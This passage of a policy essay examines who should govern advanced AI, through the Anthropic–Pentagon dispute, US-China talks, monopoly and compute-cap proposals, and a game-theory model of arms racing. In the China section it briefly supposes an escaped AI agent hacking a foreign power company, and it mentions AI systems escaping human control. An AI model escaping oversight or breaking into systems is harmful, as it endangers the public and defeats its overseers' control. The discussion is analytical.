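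Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

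Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions Lin describes. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

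### What the government was entitled to demand

Hegseth was right that unelected executives should not command the army. Thayer (2026) puts the government's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on can't keep control over lawful uses. If Claude might refuse a task in battle, the Pentagon can reasonably keep it out of weapons systems and tell contractors not to build it into them.

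This reasoning does not support the rest of Hegseth's announcement, which banned all business with Anthropic. If a locksmith refuses to make master keys for the police, they can hire another locksmith, but they would need a much better reason to forbid everyone who works for the town from buying a door lock from him. Hegseth had no such reason, and Lin held that he had no legal power to impose the ban.

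The ultimatum also resembled a racketeer's offer. Hegseth would call Anthropic dangerous only if it refused his terms, but a real danger of sabotage would not disappear because a company signed a contract. On the Washington majority's reading, the restrictions were themselves the danger, so signing would have removed it. But then "supply-chain risk" means little more than a supplier who disagrees about how the military should use its product, and telling the public that such a supplier threatens national security would be misleading.

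Anthropic's own warnings also helped the government. Foretek reported on 10 November, in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, that Thayer's institute had cited the company's statements about the threat from frontier AI. Such warnings give the state a reason to control the product, but they are also a reason to keep the limits that the Pentagon wanted to remove.

### The accord, the Force and the talks with China

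Four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives the government no new power over the companies. Only the companies made commitments, and the government made no promise about how its own agencies would use AI.

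On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Clayton to lead it. Its members include Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump's two aims for it, keeping America ahead in the technology and protecting the interests of Americans. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force will also look at how the government learns about AI-related hacks and could respond better with its existing powers. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does not present the Force as a regulator.

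A body that promotes a technology can have trouble judging its dangers. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up partly because critics thought it neglected safety for the sake of growth. The Force also has to judge the dangers of a technology in which it is supposed to keep America ahead, though it is not meant to regulate companies as the commission did. Eastern Eye reports that Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat.

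The government has also begun to talk about AI with China, its main rival. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could prevent a war if an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack, but neither government accepted a limit on what it builds.

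### Proposals for a monopoly

Some writers think only one body should build the most dangerous AI, much as Baruch wanted one authority to own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. None of the plans below is law or official policy.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium* in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else but still allow narrower systems. They argued that this would reduce the chance of a system escaping human control and let members share the benefits. They did not address whether governments would agree to it.

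Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected an American monopoly instead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that the government would take over the development of advanced AI in the late 2020s, arguing that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies and that nobody should leave such a powerful weapon to a company's chief executive. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI before China does. Its plan would not have created a monopoly, because it did not propose to ban private competitors.

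The objections to an American monopoly are serious. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if America tried to build a decisive weapon, China would be more likely to sabotage the project than to wait for it to succeed.

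Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development, proposes a different arrangement in *The Closing Window* (2026). States would ban all training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. Existing models could keep running.

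A monopolist forbids others to do what it does itself, so it has to justify its exclusive authority. Barnett's cap would also bind the states that enforce it, which makes it much easier to justify to outsiders. But it would be intrusive, since Barnett thinks inspectors might have to interview researchers about their work.

### Two governments that build because of each other

Officials in Washington cite competition from China as a reason not to slow down. That competition is real, but each country's programme has grown partly in response to the other's. In July 2017, soon after a Google DeepMind program beat the world's best Go player at a match in China, the Chinese government announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which gave Beijing another reason to make its own. When the Chinese company DeepSeek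 released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry. Both governments also want AI for economic growth, so their reactions to each other explain only part of what they do.

A small example with invented figures shows how two governments can get stuck in this position. The figures represent the harm each country can expect, including accidents and attacks, with the American figure first.

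| | China restrains itself | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **America restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 80, 20 |
| **America builds** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

Suppose the United States and China can each expect harm of 50 if both build advanced AI, 80 if only the other builds it, and 10 if neither does. While both are building, an American official can truthfully tell voters that stopping alone would raise their expected harm by 30, and a Chinese official can say the same in Beijing. Yet the two programmes together raise each country's expected harm by 40 compared with neither government building.

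As with the gang and its rivals, the right baseline depends on the decision. If Congress is deciding whether to stop alone next year, it should use a baseline of 80, because the Chinese programme exists regardless of who provoked it. If the president wants special powers because he protects Americans from Chinese AI, the baseline should exclude any part of that danger that his own programme wrongly or needlessly provoked. He may reply that China would have built its models anyway, which is the AI companies' replaceability argument on a larger scale. He is no better placed than the companies are to judge that argument fairly.

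In this example neither government wants to build if the other doesn't, since building alone leads to harm of 20, compared with 10 if both hold back. But neither can see what the other is doing. Suppose the Americans think there is a 40 per cent chance that China is building in secret. If they hold back, they can expect harm of 38 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80). If they build, they can expect 32 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50), so they build. Now suppose inspections reduce that chance to 10 per cent. The expected harm is then 17 if they hold back and 23 if they build, so they hold back, as they would at any chance below 25 per cent.

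Governments may be less peaceful than this. Suppose a country building alone would dominate the other and face harm of only 5. Each would then prefer to build regardless of what the other did, so trust would not be enough. Verification could still help if each side resumed building when it caught the other cheating. Even with a one-in-five chance of getting caught, a country that cheated could expect harm of 14 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50), more than the 10 it would face by keeping its word.

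Inspectors would have to verify restraint, not just report how strong each side's AI systems are. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competing AI teams and finds that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

### Whether anyone could verify restraint

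Barnett thinks verification is possible now but may not be later. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and large data centres hold most of them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Relatively few researchers can advance the technology, so a government might not be able to recruit many of them in secret.

However, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a handful of chips can run it, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

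The governments that would make such an agreement are also among the main obstacles to it. Barnett points out that they may stockpile chips before a ban, or keep them in military data centres that foreign inspectors can't enter. Even a government with no secret programme may be unable to prove it. If the Pentagon makes AI part of its most secret work, China will find it harder to believe that the US is holding back, and Chinese officials will have a real reason to keep building.

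A government that says it builds advanced AI only because its rival does should be willing to take steps that would let both stop. It could offer inspections and support research on monitoring chips. If it refuses, it can still say the foreign danger is real, but it can't claim it had no choice.

### Voters, judges and secrets

The American government has a much better claim to authority over AI than Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei admits that nobody elected him, while voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. Unlike a shopkeeper in a protection racket, Anthropic could also sue the Pentagon before judges whom the Pentagon doesn't control, and it won one of its two cases.

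Elections give citizens little control over such decisions, though. No American has voted on whether a machine may choose whom to kill, and few voters would change their choice of president over it. Pettit's standard requires that citizens share control of the policy itself, which they can't do if they don't know what it is.

The Pentagon has kept some of its planning from voters. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, an advisory panel on future military technology led by Elon Musk, the weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the former congressional leader Newt Gingrich. Three watchdog groups sued because they think the law requires such a panel to meet in public and include a balance of views. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records. She has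 not yet decided whether the Pentagon broke the law. Musk's xAI sells AI to the Pentagon, so voters have good reason to want to know what he advises.

Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing the flaws in a missile system would help an enemy. But Grogan expects a lasting split between public AI and classified systems whose abilities outsiders can't measure. If that happens, citizens will have to take the government's word about both the foreign danger and its own programme. Their support would then be weak evidence that its authority is legitimate, like the support of Williams's subjects who believe what their rulers have taught them.

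### People who have no vote

People outside the United States have even less control. If an American model helps someone make a new disease, borders will not stop the disease. A nurse in Nairobi can't vote in American elections, and the Super Intelligence Force has no duty to listen to her.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how easily both sides can overlook foreigners. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence. Lin noted that one of the supply-chain laws lets the government exclude suppliers without first giving them a hearing, presumably because Congress expected most of them to be foreigners with no constitutional right to one.

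The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, nearly everyone in the world should have a say in nearly everything. That would be unworkable, and no government will accept it for its tax rates. A narrower version seems right for AI. A government may put its own citizens first when it hands out benefits, but this does not entitle it to impose a serious risk on other people without asking them.

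The usual reply, that foreigners have their own governments to speak for them, is somewhat true for the Chinese and hardly true for Kenyans. China's government now has a channel to Washington, though its citizens can't vote it out. If the United States can't give foreigners a vote, it could at least let international inspectors examine its most dangerous AI systems, and it could share the tools for defending against them. Nozick would call the tools compensation. They would not give the United States authority over foreigners, but they would leave foreigners with less reason to complain about its AI programme.

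### If the state needs fewer people

Citizens' control over their governments may depend on technology. Tilly argued that European rulers granted rights because they needed their subjects' money and military service. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state could lose much of its reason to serve its citizens if AI did the work it now needs from them.

The American government still depends heavily on working people, because taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of its revenue. If machines did most paid work, the government would have to raise much of that money from the companies that own the machines, and might bargain with a few executives instead of millions of voters. Even those executives might have little leverage. When Anthropic withheld its agreement, Hegseth turned to other suppliers. Grogan adds that a government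 with its own copy of an open-weight model depends on no supplier at all.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet commanders planned to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they supported collapsed partly because elite troops refused to take part. An army of machines might have carried out the attack. Losing the possibility of refusal is a stronger argument against fully autonomous weapons than their present unreliability, because it would still apply if they worked perfectly.

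This is a forecast, because no state has yet been able to do without its people. The closest evidence comes from governments funded by oil. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) covered a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Oil also replaces only the taxpayers, so a ruler funded by it still needs soldiers, clerks and police, any of whom may turn against him.

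Rights can also outlast the needs that produced them. When the United States ended conscription in 1973, the men who were no longer drafted kept the right to vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. To follow Norway's example, countries would need firm public control over their governments before AI replaces much of the work those governments depend on.
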